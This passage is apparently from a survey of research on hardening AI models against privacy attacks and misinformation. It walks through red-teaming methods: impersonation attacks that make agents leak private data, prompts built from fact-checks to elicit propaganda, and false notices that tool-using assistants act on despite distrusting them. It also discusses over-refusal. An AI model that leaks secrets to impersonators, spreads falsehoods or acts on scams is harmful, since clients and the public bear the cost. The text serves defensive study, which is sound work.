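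Both searches use a score called leak velocity, which measures how much the sender leaks and how soon. If there are $K$ private items and the sender leaks item $i$ in its $l_i$-th action, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{\log l_i}{1+\log l_i}\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+\log l_i}.$$

An item that leaks in the first action contributes 1, since $\log 1 = 0$. With natural logarithms, an item that leaks in the second action contributes 0.59, one that leaks in the tenth contributes 0.30, and one that never leaks contributes 0. If a sender holds three items and leaks one in its first action, another in its fourth, and never leaks the third, its leak velocity is $(1 + 0.42 + 0)/3 = 0.47$.

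Leak velocity gives the search a finer signal than whether a leak occurred, because an attack scores higher the sooner it gets the information. But a defence can improve its score just by delaying a leak, which may not help the client whose secret still gets out. Leak velocity also differs from the attack success rate. With the basic instructions, GPT-4.1-mini had an average leak velocity of 31.2% across 100 test scenarios, but it leaked something in 37.6% of the runs.

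### From consent checks to identity checks

For the search, Zhang and Yang chose five other scenarios in which the basic instructions led to very little leakage. All three agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini. After each search, they ran every scenario another 20 times.

| Stage | Recipient's approach | Sender's rule | Average leak velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ask for the information | Maintain high privacy standards | 3.4% |
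| After first attack search | Claim consent and urgency | Unchanged | 76.0% |
| After first defence search | Unchanged | Get the data subject's explicit consent | 2.5% |
| After second attack search | Pose as the data subject and give consent | Unchanged | 42.2% |
| After second defence search | Unchanged | Check the sender's identity, then wait for a direct reply from the data subject | 7.1% |

The first defence stopped the sender from accepting the recipient's word that the data subject had agreed. But the sender still had to recognise a genuine consent message, and the recipient forged one. The recipient sent the forgery from its own account, which the sender could have noticed by checking who sent it.

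The second defence instructs the sender to make that check using a state machine, a procedure with fixed stages and rules for moving between them. After a request, the sender asks the data subject for consent and waits. Only a message from the data subject's own account can end the wait. The recipient can write anything but can't send from that account, so this rule is harder to get round than one based on a message's content.

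Zhang and Yang found no third attack that increased the leakage, though a longer search might find one. They tested every attack against every defence, and the later defences were more robust overall, so the defence wasn't simply cycling between old weaknesses.

For comparison, the researchers had a language model write a comprehensive defence without any search. This defence required the sender to verify each requester's identity and need for the information. Against the basic requests, leak velocity was 1.4%, lower than the 3.4% at the start. After an attack search aimed at this defence, leak velocity rose to 46.3%.

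### Other models and other scenarios

Zhang and Yang then tested other models as the sender, using the same instructions. The table shows average leak velocity against the impersonation attack.

| Sender | With the consent check | With the identity check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.4% | 11.6% |
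| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The identity check helped the first three models but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-nano or GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers suggest that weaker models can't reliably follow such a detailed procedure. With only the consent check, GPT-OSS-20B leaked more at high reasoning effort (25.2%) than at low (11.7%), often because its reasoning began with a claim that it had consent.

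The 0.0% for GPT-4.1 needs some caution because the attacks had been developed against GPT-4.1-mini. When Zhang and Yang ran a new search for attacks on GPT-4.1 with the consent check, the first attempts all failed, but the search eventually found substantial weaknesses.

The instructions carried over better to new scenarios. The researchers had Gemini adapt the impersonation attack for each of the 100 test scenarios, using the most successful examples as a guide. Leak velocity was 32.4% with the consent check and 4.9% with the identity check.

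Impersonation also worked on a real product. GPT-5.1, working in the ChatGPT Atlas browser with a live Outlook account, disclosed a person's mental-health diagnosis in three of five trials. Five trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95%), but they show that the weakness isn't confined to the simulation.

### The cost in helpfulness

To test for over-refusal, Zhang and Yang replaced the attacker with someone who only wanted to chat. With the basic instructions, 93.4% of the sender's actions were helpful. The consent check lowered this to 88.5%, and the identity check to 31.2%. A sender waiting for the data subject to reply may ignore everything else.

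Adding one sentence that told the sender to deal promptly with messages unrelated to sensitive information raised the figure to 96.2%. Leak velocity fell slightly, from 7.1% to 5.2%. The researchers conclude that helpfulness is the easier of the two problems.

But small talk doesn't resemble the attacks. A closer harmless comparison would be a legitimate request for private information, such as one from a recipient whom the data subject really has authorised. The data subject never consents in the simulations, so the results don't show whether the hardened sender would share the information if the data subject did consent.

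### Instructions instead of retraining

This search never changed the sender's parameters. In the notation for a round, $M_{t+1} = M_t$, and only the model's instructions differ. Developers can therefore deploy the defence quickly, read exactly what it requires and withdraw it if it causes trouble. Unlike defensive fine-tuning, it also can't make the model forget an earlier repair.

However, the defence works only while the instructions are present and the model follows them. Nasr and colleagues broke defences of this type with adaptive attacks, although they tested jailbreaks and prompt injection, not conversations between agents. A sturdier way to check identity is to have ordinary software compare a message's account with the customer's record and withhold the address until they match, so that persuading the model isn't enough to obtain it.

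Software controls such as account checks can't always determine how much an assistant should reveal, though. If a manager asks why an employee missed a meeting, the assistant may have to choose between saying "she had an appointment" and naming the clinic.

### Training on people's judgements

For such cases, developers can train on human judgements of what the assistant should have said. Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on pairs of responses by AI agents. The annotators marked whether each response leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, then said which response they preferred and why. Two annotators agreed on whether a response leaked something 78.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.56, so people often disagree about what an assistant may share.

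The researchers measured the shares of responses with a leak, with an omission, and with neither, which they called clean. GPT-5.5 leaked in 23.3% of the test scenarios and gave a clean response in 63.2%. When instructed to protect privacy, it leaked in 14.5% and gave a clean response in 70.7%. The same instruction reduced Claude Opus 4.7's leaks from 34.1% to 22.8% but increased its omissions from 10.8% to 16.5%. These scenarios are harder than ordinary work because the researchers kept only those in which a model had leaked.

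They then used reinforcement learning to train small open models. The table shows the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B without a privacy instruction.

| Source of the reward | Leaks | Omissions | Clean responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Search for listed words and phrases | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Reward model trained on the annotations | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
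| Judge that reads the annotations for each scenario | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The first two methods reduced leaks partly by making the model leave out more of what the user needed. The last one halved the leaks without making the model leave out more. Its judge compares new responses using people's comments on two earlier responses to the same scenario, which give it some guidance on what was private and what was necessary there. The researchers also deducted points for very short responses, because a model can avoid leaks by saying almost nothing.

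Two-thirds of the trained model's responses still had a leak or an omission. The word-search method used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The researchers also didn't run a new search for attacks against the trained models, which a second round of the cycle would require. Combining these annotations with Zhang and Yang's attacker would be a natural next step, but the annotators would have to judge many more conversations as the attacks changed.

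### Facts that no record contains

Both approaches assume that the assistant has been given the private fact. A model that works out a writer's city from a tram line and a school holiday has no such fact to protect. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines this kind of attack, using a prompt template from earlier work by Staab and colleagues. The attacker gives a model someone's ordinary writing and asks for attributes such as age, location or gender. For $N$ people and $k$ attributes, the attacker's accuracy is

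$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_u^{(j)} = y_u^{(j)}\big],$$

where $y_u^{(j)}$ is person $u$'s true attribute $j$, $\hat y_u^{(j)}$ is the model's guess, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. High accuracy alone doesn't prove that the text gave anything away. If 70% of the people in a test are men, a model that always guesses "man" will be right 70% of the time without reading a word.

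Small clues can also combine to identify someone. Suppose a city has 500,000 residents, and one of them reveals in separate posts that she is a nurse, has twins and keeps bees. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 100 keeps bees, and these traits are independent, only about one person fits all three. A filter that examines one post at a time would probably pass all three posts. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy* (2025) uses language models to estimate a document's privacy risk by a more careful form of this reasoning.

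Unlearning offers little help here. To stop the model from recognising the city, a developer would have to remove its knowledge of tram lines and school holidays, which other users need. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because these posts may never have been in the training data.

A developer could train the model to decline to profile people, but has to choose what counts as a failure. If the judge counts only correct guesses, the model can avoid failure by guessing wrongly, which would mean making false claims about real people. Counting every attempt to profile someone avoids this problem and doesn't require the judge to know the truth. The training set would still need similar but harmless requests that the model should answer. For example, a user may ask what her own posts reveal so that she can edit them, or a doctor may ask what a patient's description of his symptoms suggests.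 The text and the inference can be the same in a proper request and an improper one, so the model again has to consider who is asking and why.

A model's refusals also protect people only from those who use that model. The attacker in *Stop Tracking Me!* can choose any model, including an open one without safeguards, and run it on public text. The other defence is to change the text before anyone posts it. A developer could train one model to rewrite a post and another to guess the writer's attributes from the result, rewarding the first for keeping the meaning while preventing correct guesses. This would let the defence train against an attack, but a stronger guesser could appear after the post was public, when the writer could no longer be sure of withdrawing every copy.

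## Hardening models against writing and repeating falsehoods

A false claim about the news is harder for a judge to check than a leaked customer address, which the judge can compare with the company's records. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* gives an example from June 2026, when Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The true and false reports can be identical except for the name of the country, so a judge can't tell which is true from the model's answer alone and needs evidence about the shelling.

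### What the judge has to know

Without such evidence, a judge may go by how believable a text looks. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate stories about recent events that were intended to be misleading, then had GPT-4o-mini keep those that seemed credible and worth sharing. It kept 8,201. Two annotators checked 150 of these and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. Training a model to reject this collection would mostly teach it to reject true statements.

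Facts can also change after training. Suppose developers correct a model by training it to answer that a company has not agreed to a merger, and a month later the company agrees to one. The corrected answer is now false, and if the developers replay old examples in later training rounds, they will keep teaching it.

Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem either, because a user who asks who shelled the monastery may then turn to the outlets that spread the rumour.

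### Turning fact-checks into attacks

Testers can avoid deciding what is true themselves by starting from claims that fact-checkers have already investigated. For *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) collected 9,815 fact-checks that organisations in India and the United States published between 2022 and 2024. They used local sources because false stories depend on local people and conflicts, so a translated set of American test questions would miss many of the stories that circulate in India.

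They turned the fact-checks into attacks in three steps:

1. Software converts each false claim into an embedding and groups similar claims. Each group stands for a broader narrative, and isolated claims drop out.
2. GPT-4o turns each group into a knowledge graph, which is a map of the people, places and organisations in the claims and the connections between them. An attacker model that reads the fact-checks themselves may copy the corrections along with the falsehoods, and the graph helps to prevent this.
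3. The attacker model uses the graph to write a request for a social media post that fits the narrative. A judge model checks that the request is clearly harmful, and a researcher who knows the language and country reviews it.

| Language and country | Fact-checks | Narratives |
|---|---|---|
| English, India | 3,337 | 165 |
| Hindi, India | 3,199 | 149 |
| English, United States | 2,633 | 109 |
| Spanish, United States | 646 | 78 |

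Each narrative produced one attack. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Several of these models had attack success rates above 80% in every language and country. They are now old, but much newer models still rarely refused to promote conspiracy theories in the persuasion tests by Kowal and colleagues.

Grouping the claims raised attack success by an average of 14% over using single claims, and the knowledge graphs added another 9%. Cuevas and colleagues don't consider the second gain substantial. They value the graphs more because a red team can read them to see which people and events the false stories in a country focus on.

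The Llama models resisted the Spanish attacks better than the English ones, although the researchers had expected models to be weaker outside English. The smaller Llama was weaker in Hindi after slight changes to the request. Language can also matter for ordinary questions. In *AI Misinformation Monitor* (2025), Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues report that ten leading chatbots gave a false answer or none to more than half of the news questions in Russian and Chinese.

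In Anecdoctoring, GPT-4o built the graphs, wrote the attacks, judged the responses and was one of the targets, so people checked 200 of its verdicts. Fleiss's kappa between the judge and two human coders was 0.96 for the American sample and 0.65 for the Indian one, where one coder was much stricter than the other. Judging was fairly easy because fact-checkers had already established that the stories were false, and GPT-4o only had to decide whether the model had complied.

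Cuevas and colleagues carried out the attack but did not retrain a model. Their collection would suit a full round of attack, defence and evaluation, since a developer could train on some narratives and test on the rest, or train on the claims from 2022 and 2023 and test on those from 2024.

### Training on false claims and their corrections

Fact-checks can also be used to defend models against misinformation. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi et al., 2025) proposes "model immunisation", a form of supervised fine-tuning that trains a model on false claims labelled as false and teaches it to produce the corrections. The name comes from inoculation theory in psychology, which holds that people resist a misleading argument better after meeting a weakened version of it.

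The method requires developers to decide how much of the training data should be false claims (the dose) and to label each one as false so that the model doesn't learn it as a fact. They also have to keep the false claims in a separate store, with a record of each one's source, and draw them from many subjects and languages.

Raza and colleagues trained four open models of between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters on 30,609 ordinary questions and answers mixed with 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, each paired with a correction taken from a fact-checker. The false claims made up 5% of the examples. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models rejected 76.0% of 200 held-out false claims, up from 45.8%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by half a point.

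One of the four, Mistral 7B, went through training at several doses.

| Share of false claims in training | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The first row shows the original model. A model trained only on the ordinary questions would be a better baseline, because any fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a claim. But the steady rise as the share of corrections increases is good evidence that the corrections have an effect. Above 10%, adding more corrections brings little further improvement, and general knowledge begins to decline.

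A more serious weakness of the rejection rate is that all 200 test claims are false, so a model that called every claim false would score 100%. Raza and colleagues recognise that immunisation might cause over-refusal but leave the question to later work. Without a test that pairs the false claims with similar true ones, it is unclear how much of the 30-point gain comes from better judgement and how much from a greater tendency to call any claim false.

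### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

An assistant that can send messages and make payments may do harm by acting on a falsehood, even if it never repeats it. Kanaan and colleagues wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations and paired each with a genuine notice from the same organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments, much as common scams do, and 117 gave false details of schedules, places or procedures. The researchers first asked a model to rate a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then gave it the user's request to act on the notice and simulated tools for doing so.

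In the table, "distrusted" means the model rated the notice 3 or lower. The warning was a short message telling the model to expect misleading information.

| Model | False notices acted on | Distrusted notices acted on | False notices acted on after a warning | Genuine notices acted on, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% → 97% |
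| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% → 48% |

A model that can recognise a doubtful notice may well act on it anyway. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost a full point, but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. The user's wording had a much larger effect. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to deal with it appropriately, without requesting the action directly, harmful actions fell to 54% of their former level. The number of genuine tasks the models completed also fell by a similar proportion.

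Gemini refused every notice that asked for a password or payment, but acted on 48% of the false schedules and procedures, which it had given an average rating of 1.7. Some of these failures are debatable, because a model cannot check the real date of a fictional organisation's meeting and the user has asked it to put the date in the calendar. A careful human assistant might enter the date and add a warning. The study counts an action as harmful even if the model adds a warning, so its results can't distinguish a careful assistant from a careless one.

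Asking for the rating also reduced harmful actions. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and from 29% to 48% for Gemini. Developers who include that step in their tests will therefore overestimate a model's safety in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a rating.

If one notice in 100 is false, the warning would make Gemini fail to carry out about 185 genuine requests for each harmful action prevented. That might be acceptable for bank transfers, but hardly for calendar entries.

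Kanaan and colleagues then tried defensive fine-tuning on two of the models, using 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action. They also trained a control version on genuine notices alone, with the same amount of training. The tests used 204 real attacks from archives, consisting of 104 claims from fact-checking sites and 100 scam text messages.

| Model and test | Attacks acted on: original | Control | Defended | Genuine requests completed, control → defended |
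|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% → 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% → 99.0% |

The control, which trained on genuine tasks alone, made both models more willing to act on false notices. The improvement must therefore come from the refusals in the defence's training data, and a developer who adds only examples of helpful tool use may make an assistant easier to deceive. The defended Gemma was the safer of the two models when it rated notices first, but it failed to carry out about one genuine request in six. Without the rating, both models completed nearly all the genuine requests but let through many more attacks. Llama's result without the rating also varied so much between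 three training runs that its difference from the control could be due to chance.

### Do the repairs reach new falsehoods?

Both studies tested their models on material outside the training set, though it was not very different from the training material. In a separate experiment, Raza and colleagues trained a model on health claims alone. It rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political ones. The four original models rejected about 46% of false claims on average. If that rate applied to this model in every subject before training, roughly half of the improvement carried over to science and politics.

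They attribute this to style, arguing that false claims share habits of language such as vague attribution ("some experts believe"), invented citations and questions that assume a falsehood. A model that learns to spot these habits could recognise a new false claim without knowing the facts. This may work for much health misinformation, but the false report about the monastery can be written without any of these habits, and plenty of honest reports use vague attribution. A model that relies on style will also miss falsehoods written like news agency reports.

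Kanaan and colleagues set a harder test in one respect, since they trained on notices generated by a model and tested on real scams and rumours that people had circulated. But the model could take the same actions in training and testing. The archive of fact-checked claims was also less demanding than it sounds, since only 30 in a sample of 50 contained a concrete instruction. They list unfamiliar tools, longer conversations and adaptive attacks as future work.

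A more demanding test would be to freeze the trained model and try it on false claims that first appear in the following months. Raza and colleagues recommend this test but did not run it, and they suggest "booster" training as new claims emerge. Boosters would always arrive late, because a fact-checker has to investigate a claim before anyone can write the correction. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, tests commercial chatbots on false claims that are still spreading.

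### NewsGuard's audits

For each audit, NewsGuard takes ten false claims from its catalogue and puts each to a chatbot in three ways, making 30 prompts. The prompts come from three imaginary users described in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*: one asks neutrally whether the claim is true, another assumes it is and asks for details, and the third wants help spreading it. Analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

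NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to zero.

Other editions provide context for those two months. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* covers the first audit, from July 2024. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, cover June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers July.

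| Audit | False | No answer | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

August 2024 was an unusually good month to start from. The share of false answers rose by 17 percentage points from that month, but by five from July 2024. The share of correct answers also rose between the two Augusts, from 51% to 65%. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, and some of the answers they gave instead were correct and others were false.

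Whether that is progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than none. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a missing answer cost 1 and a false answer cost $k$. Per 100 prompts, the totals for the two Augusts are

$$C_{2024} = 18k + 31, \qquad C_{2025} = 35k,$$

and they are equal when $k = 31/17$, or about 1.8. Anyone who thinks a false answer is more than 1.8 times as bad as no answer should conclude that the chatbots got worse. NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate" that adds false answers to non-responses, which amounts to setting $k = 1$, and by that measure they improved, from 49% to 35%.

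The same penalties determine when a model should answer a single question. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when $k(1-p) < 1$, or $p > 1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, it should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With $k = 10$, which might suit medical questions, it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Developers set something like $k$ whenever they choose how to reward an admission of ignorance, as Microsoft did for Phi-4.

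This calculation treats every missing answer as a loss, but NewsGuard writes a third of its prompts in the role of a propagandist. Refusing to write propaganda is a good response, yet the audit counts it as a failure unless the chatbot also identifies the claim as false. The overall rates combine all three imaginary users, so they can't show how many of the lost refusals were worth keeping.

In January 2026 the rate was just over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate.

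### How much can 30 answers show?

The Decoder reports that the two best chatbots in August 2025 were Claude, with a false-answer rate of 10% (3 out of 30), and Gemini, with 16.67% (5 out of 30). If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 26% for Claude and from 7% to 34% for Gemini, so the test can't establish which is better. A chatbot with 11 false answers, close to the average, could have a true rate between 22% and 54%.

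Even these intervals are too narrow. The 30 prompts cover only ten claims, and answers about the same claim tend to agree, as do results from reworded versions of one attack. If answers about the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 prompts give as much information as 15 independent ones.

The average over all the chatbots is based on 300 answers, but these concern the same ten claims, so it is less precise than 300 independent answers would make it. Even if answers about the same claim have a correlation of just 0.1, the 35% is uncertain by 11 points either way. In the summer of 2025, the rate went from 28% to 20% and then to 35% in consecutive months. Changes to the chatbots seem unlikely to explain that much movement, which suggests that the choice of claims matters a great deal.

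A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by testing the old and new versions of a model on the same new claims on the same day. NewsGuard can't do that for commercial products because their owners change them without notice.

### Answers from the web

NewsGuard attributes the rise to chatbots beginning to search the web. Without search, a model has no information about events after its training, and in 2024 many chatbots told users this and declined to answer questions about recent events. With search they can answer, but their answers depend on the pages they find. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that as chatbots searched and answered more often, they became more useful for some prompts but spread more falsehoods on others.

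The Pravda propaganda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. An attacker can also write pages to match the questions people are likely to ask. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks, including some on automated fact-checkers, which search for evidence as the models do. If a developer's judge looks up the truth on the web, the same planted pages could mislead both it and the model.

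Avoiding unreliable sites helps only up to a point. In June 2025 a rumour spread that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, both carried it. Six days after the rumour appeared, Talbot and Olson found that six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. NewsGuard disproved it by studying flight records and asking the company that runs the flight-tracking site, and a search for published articles would not replace either step.

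Search is a plausible cause, but this is untested because nobody ran the same chatbots on the same claims with search switched on and off. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. It is an awkward example, though, because it was already built around web search in 2024.

Publishing a correction online doesn't always stop chatbots from giving misinformation either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing its fact-checks, and received misinformation both times.

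### NewsGuard's commercial interest

NewsGuard has a financial interest in chatbots looking unreliable, because it sells red teaming to AI companies and licenses its catalogue of false claims to them. It says its red teaming cuts failures by two-thirds or more, but doesn't describe the tests behind that figure. In June 2026 it also launched a rival chatbot that draws only on sources it has rated as reliable, with a planned price of $6 a month (Stelter, 2026, *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*).

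The page that promotes this chatbot states that the leading models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time" and mentions more than a year of monthly reviews. But 35% was the rate for August 2025 alone, and the rates in the June 2025, July 2025 and January 2026 audits were lower. The counts in the audits may still be accurate, since they are based on published rules and the company invites researchers to check them with new claims. The company's interest in the results matters most when it chooses the claims, because a harder set would raise the rate without breaking any rule.

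### A more favourable test

In July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with two NewsGuard researchers to test how the six most popular chatbots in the United States respond to false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each of 15 narratives, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the chatbots, and NPR scored the responses against NewsGuard's fact-checks. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

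NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It counted mixed responses as failures, including one from Meta AI that didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. By this standard, the failure rate was about 25%, not far below the just over 28% that NewsGuard reported for January. NPR wrote in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", while NewsGuard calls them highly unreliable, a disagreement that is mostly about what failure rate to expect.

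NPR's test was also easier in some ways. None of its users was a propagandist, and it left out the less popular chatbots. Some of the narratives dated from December 2025, so reliable reports had months to appear before the test, whereas NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread.

Unlike the audits, NPR compared chatbots with search engines. It looked at the first page of results from four search engines and counted a failure when every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots left the falsehood completely unchallenged less often than search engines failed by this standard. That is a fairly strong result, because a search engine could pass with a single good link that the user might never open. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

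Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, a fair point about any red-teaming test. It has since updated some of its answers. NPR sent Microsoft questions that Bing had failed, and Bing no longer shows AI summaries for them. Bing would therefore make fewer mistakes if NPR repeated those questions, but NPR would need a new set of false stories to test whether Bing's summaries had become more accurate.

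## Training misinformation detectors against generators

Platforms and newsrooms can also use a detector, a model that reads an article and estimates whether it is false. Developers can harden a detector with the same cycle they use for a chatbot. A generator rewrites false news until the detector labels it real, which counts as a successful attack. The detector then trains on the rewritten articles, and the cycle repeats. Flagging real news as false is the equivalent of over-refusal in a chatbot.

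The label that comes with a generated article can be wrong, even though the generator is supposed to have put the error in. Most of the supposedly misleading stories that Kanaan and colleagues had people check were mislabelled. Judging these articles may therefore not be easier than judging a chatbot's own false answers, which come without labels.

### Grover, a detector of its own text

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, described the problem as a contest between an adversary and a verifier, though they ran the contest only once. Their model, Grover, writes a news article to fit a given headline, date, author and website. Raters found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it (2.42 out of 3, up from 2.19).

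The researchers made a detector by training an earlier snapshot of Grover to tell 5,000 of Grover's articles from 5,000 human-written ones. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Against the 1.5B-parameter Grover | Against the 355M Grover | Against the 124M Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover, 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
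| GPT-2, 355M | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Large, 340M | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |

The paper's summary compares 92% accuracy for Grover with 73% for the best existing detectors, but those detectors were less than a quarter of Grover's size. Against the largest generator, Grover scored about nine points higher than a GPT-2 of the same size, and the larger Grover scored another twelve points higher.

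Grover is good at detecting its own articles partly because of how it chooses words. At each step it considers only the most probable candidates, whose combined probability is $p$. Human writers have no such limit, so the chance that every token in a human article of $n$ tokens is among such candidates is about $p^n$. With $p = 0.96$, that is 1.7% for 100 tokens and almost zero for 500. A detector that assigns similar probabilities can therefore identify generated text by its lack of unlikely words. Letting the generator use these words removes this clue, but its text then drifts further from human writing as it gets longer, which gives the detector another clue.

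Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors mainly use "distributional features rather than evidence". A true article written by Grover would have the same features. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, objected that it risked confusing computer-written text with false news, and gave the example of an accurate automated summary of a basketball game. On their project page, *Grover* (2019), Zellers and colleagues add that strong detectors of this kind will also be strong generators.

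### FEVER 2.0, a contest that required evidence

FEVER 2.0, held the same year, tested systems that check claims against Wikipedia. A system had to label each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. For the first two labels, it also had to find the right sentences as evidence, and a correct label without them did not count towards its FEVER score.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, describe three phases. Builders submitted systems, breakers wrote up to 1,000 claims each to fool them, and fixers repaired the systems. The organisers gave fixers half of the breakers' claims and kept the other half for testing. If $c_a$ is the share of breaker $a$'s claims that were correctly labelled and well formed, and $f(s,a)$ is system $s$'s FEVER score on them, then

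$$\mathrm{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_a c_a\,f(s,a)}{\sum_a c_a}, \qquad \mathrm{Potency}(a) = c_a\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\big(1-f(s,a)\big).$$

Resilience measures how well a system withstands attacks, and potency measures how well a breaker causes errors. The factor $c_a$ prevents breakers from winning with mislabelled claims. Many later studies lack this safeguard.

All eight systems did worse on the breakers' claims than on ordinary ones. The system that did best on ordinary claims fell from 68.46% to 35.82%. The most resilient system scored 37.31% on the breakers' claims, but only 57.36% on ordinary ones. On nine claims that reworded Wikipedia sentences, the systems chose the right label 43% of the time on average but never found the right evidence, which a test that checked only labels would have missed.

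Only one team submitted a repaired system. The team improved retrieval for claims that combine facts from several pages and added rules for date arithmetic. The system's ordinary score rose from 67.08% to 68.80% and its resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%. The team had written attacks of these kinds itself, so it knew part of the test well. But *DeSePtion* (2020), which reports the same resilience score, points out that the team's claims were designed to be hard for its own system. The contest ended there, so nobody learned whether a second set of attacks would have undone the gain.

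### Changing the instructions through debate

Tian, Ho and Chen (2025), in *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, repeat the contest without changing any model's weights. The generator and the detector are language models, and only their instructions change. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator, DeepSeek V3, rewrites a false story to make it more believable while keeping its meaning.
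2. Two teams of debaters, all running on GPT-4o mini, argue over whether the story is true. They make opening statements, question and rebut each other, and close, and another model decides who won.
3. Language models turn the debate into a critique of the story and use the critique to rewrite the generator's instructions.
4. If the judge accepted the story as true, the framework copies the generator's strategy from its instructions into those of the team arguing that the story is false.

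This method takes about 4,000 tokens per story per round, works with models available only through a paid service, and produces instructions that people can read. But in the fourth step, the detector gets information about the generator's instructions that a real platform would rarely have.

The researchers tested the rewritten stories on five other detectors, using Chinese social media posts (Weibo21) and English celebrity gossip (GossipCop). The table shows F1 for false stories, here on a scale from 0 to 1. ENDEF is a small trained model. ARG and its cheaper version, ARG-D, each combine a small trained model with a language model's reasoning. Only ARG was also tested in a second round, and its last figure is the result of that round.

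| Detector | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
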